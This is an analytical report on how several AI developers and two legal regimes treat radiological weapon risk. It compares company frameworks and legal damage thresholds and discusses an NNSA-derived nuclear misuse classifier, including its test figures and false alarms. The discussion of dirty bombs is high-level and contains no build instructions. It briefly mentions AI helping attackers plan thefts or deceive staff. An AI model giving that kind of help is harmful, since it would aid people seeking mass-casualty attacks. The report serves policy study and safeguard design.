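Amazon applied an overall CBRN capability threshold to Nova 2.0 Lite. A capability threshold is the level of model ability at which a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards, and its wording affects what happens after a finding like Amazon's. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that at least twelve developers have published such frameworks. Since 2025, two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, have given radiological risk a smaller role in their voluntary policies.

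### OpenAI's reasons for the change

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept biological and chemical weapons as a tracked category. OpenAI tests major new models against set thresholds in this category and must have safeguards ready before it releases a model that crosses them. The framework moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a research category, where OpenAI is still working out how AI might cause severe harm and how to test for it. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about building these weapons.

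Under the research category, OpenAI would worry about a model that significantly sped up someone's progress toward a nuclear weapon, but about radiological weapons only if the model made one possible. A model that only saved time on radiological questions, as Google DeepMind found with Gemini 3 Pro, would probably not meet the radiological threshold.

OpenAI justified the move mainly with facts about nuclear weapons. The knowledge needed to build one is extensive and classified, fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and legal controls prevent full study of the subject outside a classified setting. These reasons don't apply well to a dirty bomb, which needs neither fissile material nor much expertise. Amazon also tested radiological planning with about 120 members of the public, which would have been difficult if the subject were mostly classified.

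OpenAI calls radiological risks "related but distinct" and says it will study nuclear risks first because they are probably much more severe, which is a better reason for giving radiological weapons less attention. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A dirty bomb could meet several of the other criteria, but most would kill few people, and the billions of dollars in costs that GAO projects fall far below OpenAI's threshold. However, OpenAI tracks both biological and chemical threats, even though it considers chemical threats less severe.

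OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting legal requirements, lists radiological risk under CBRN again. Of its three CBRN tiers, the first covers models that offer little beyond public information, the second covers help for novices with known chemical or biological threats, and the third covers novel threats, with only biological examples. A model that helped a novice build a dirty bomb would fit neither of the upper two tiers as described. OpenAI repeats its 2025 reasons almost word for word and promises more work on nuclear and radiological threats.

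### Anthropic's move to chemical and biological thresholds

Anthropic set two thresholds for all CBRN weapons in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it was using in 2025. The lower threshold applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher one applied to models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources.

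In practice, Anthropic concentrated on biology. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it ran no radiological or nuclear tests itself. It relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company to protect sensitive information, and Anthropic does not publish the results. Anthropic has also said the deployment safeguards for its lower threshold are primarily about chemical and biological weapons.

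Version 3.0 of the policy, from 24 February 2026, removed radiological and nuclear risks altogether. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new text. Their commentary for the research organisation GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, suggests that Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy, which runs to version 3.3 in May, gives no reason either (Anthropic, 2026).

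Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) offers some support for that suggestion. It covers four priority threats, two involving chemical and biological weapons and two involving AI sabotage and automated research. Anthropic says its policy uses "catastrophic" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A dirty bomb would do far less harm than that. The definition is a weaker reason for dropping nuclear risk, because a single nuclear explosion in a city could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Anthropic may have dropped it because it judged AI unlikely to cause such an explosion, but that reason would concern probability rather than severity.

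The newer thresholds appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The card has a section on chemical and biological risk but none on radiological or nuclear risk. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes, which it says covers all four CBRN threats.

### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

The partnership with the NNSA also produced a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories, as a spam filter does. After testing Claude models in a secure environment for a year, NNSA staff gave Anthropic a list of indicators for telling worrying conversations about nuclear weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on hundreds of invented prompts. It detected 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled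 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly.

Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. Real conversations are overwhelmingly harmless, so false alarms matter much more in use than in the test. If there were 300 prompts, for example, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4 percent of harmless prompts could still, by chance, flag none of those 80.

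The classifier produced false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of Claude's traffic. Some came from people discussing news about the Middle East, and a second system that reviews flagged conversations as a group classed these as harmless. The classifier also flagged dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

Anthropic's announcement never mentions radiological devices, and the detection rate is for questions about nuclear weapons. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), a trade newsletter, linked the classifier to dirty bombs, but nothing in the announcement supports this. The NNSA's list of indicators is not public and may include radiological ones. If it doesn't, the 96 percent figure doesn't apply to dirty bombs. Radiological misuse may also need its own indicators, because radioactive sources have many ordinary uses in medicine and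 industry.

### How four developers compare

Google DeepMind and Amazon both still include radiological risk, but each makes its final decision about CBRN as a whole. Amazon does this even though its experiment tested the four domains separately. The table covers voluntary policies and published tests, not the documents that companies write to comply with the law.

| Developer | Place of radiological risk | Separate radiological threshold | Published radiological results |
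|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research category, with nuclear | No | Combined with nuclear (o1, 2024) |
| Anthropic | Absent since February 2026 | No | None |
| Google DeepMind | Part of CBRN | No | In outline (Gemini 3 Pro, 2025) |
| Amazon | Part of CBRN | In its experiment only | Yes |

Amazon has published the most informative radiological results, but they are hard to interpret because it's unclear whether radiological help alone could have put a model over the company's overall CBRN threshold.

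### The industry's workshops on nuclear security

The Frontier Model Forum has concentrated on nuclear material and facilities. In 2025 it held a series of workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The experts there considered the most serious outcomes to be theft of nuclear material usable in a nuclear device and sabotage of a nuclear facility, causing severe harm to people and the environment. The workshops avoided weapon design because progress on that subject is hard without classified information.

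Because the experts see material as the main bottleneck, the Forum suggests that improving security at nuclear sites may be more useful than concentrating on what AI models can do. It also notes that knowledge that is dangerous in itself is harder to identify in nuclear security than in biology and chemistry. Much of the dangerous information concerns how particular sites protect themselves, and AI developers can't easily test for it because they don't have access to it. The experts thought AI could in theory help attackers plan or deceive staff, but the Forum treats these concerns as preliminary.

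The Forum's account of the workshops doesn't discuss dirty bombs or the radioactive sources that hospitals, factories and laboratories hold. Sabotaging a nuclear facility to spread radiation would require defeating that facility's security, but someone building a dirty bomb could take a source from any site that has one, so the conclusion about site security may not apply to dirty bombs. Nuclear security follows a graded approach, in which the most sensitive targets get the strictest protection, and most radioactive sources get less than bomb material does. AI help with planning a theft might therefore be more useful for stealing a source, or it might be unnecessary because the security is already weak.

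The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the wider programme that includes the workshops, covers both "nuclear and radiological threats", so the omission may simply reflect where the Forum chose to start.

### Legal definitions and the $1 billion test

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. It requires major developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model will give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing any of these weapons. The risk counts as catastrophic only if the model would contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

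The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also treats CBRN as one category. OpenAI uses its governance framework to comply with both the Code and the California law. The framework's CBRN category includes attacks and accidents and covers materials as well as weapons, so a dirty bomb clearly belongs in it.

OpenAI's voluntary definition of severe harm sets thresholds dozens of times higher than California's for casualties and hundreds of times higher for damage. One dirty bomb could therefore count as a catastrophe under the law but fall below the company's thresholds. Anthropic acknowledges a similar difference and says it deals with legal definitions in separate compliance documents.

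A dirty bomb could easily fall short of the law's casualty threshold, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The worst radiological incident in the POICN database caused 50 casualties. OpenAI's summary of the threshold mentions only deaths, which would exclude even more attacks.

The damage test is more likely to apply. An attack that killed nobody could still cause more than $1 billion in damage by contaminating buildings, and GAO's projection of billions of dollars in costs suggests that this is realistic. But the accident in Washington State was expected to cost just over $100 million, about a tenth of the legal minimum, and the clean-up in Goiânia cost less.

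GAO also counts wider social and economic costs, while the California law refers to property, so lost wages and sales might not qualify. An attack that cost $3 billion would fall below the law's threshold if only a quarter of that, $750 million, was property damage. A developer could also argue that basic advice about a dirty bomb is not "expert-level assistance", because building one takes so little expertise. The law could therefore exclude some dirty bombs, even though it names radiological weapons.

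### Whether to group or separate the two risks

The best arguments for grouping the two risks are practical. The NNSA already tests models for both, and largely the same technical experts graded both kinds of plan in Amazon's experiment. Few people have the necessary knowledge, and information about the security of nuclear sites and radioactive sources can be sensitive. A developer would waste effort by building two partnerships with the same agency. A broad legal category also gives some protection against changes in voluntary policies. Anthropic removed radiological risk from its policy, but still had to address a law that names that risk in its compliance framework.

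Dirty bombs and fission weapons don't need to share a threshold or a result, since the same experts can assess both and report on them separately, as they did for Amazon. Because the barriers differ, a model might help a great deal with dirty bombs and hardly at all with fission weapons, and a combined rating of "moderate" would hide that. Grouping the weapons also makes it easy to apply a reason that is true of one to the other, as OpenAI did with fissile material and classified design knowledge.

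Separate reporting could show an attacker which model gives the most radiological help. Developers can reduce that risk by fixing the problem before they publish and by leaving out details, as Amazon's researchers did.

Developers also have good reason to classify radiological risk below the catastrophic level. OpenAI warns that a novel biological weapon could cause millions of deaths, which no dirty bomb could. Testers' time is limited, and strict safeguards can block legitimate uses, including questions from people who work with radioactive sources. A developer that wants to prevent the most deaths should probably devote more resources to biological risk. This argument is weaker if the developer also wants to prevent economic damage.

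Developers could give radiological risk a lower priority and still set a threshold for it. That threshold could trigger refusals, monitoring and a separate test, while developers keep their most restrictive measures for weapons that could kill thousands or millions. Amazon's response to its radiological finding was close to this, but a developer with a written threshold would already be committed to act when it learned the result.
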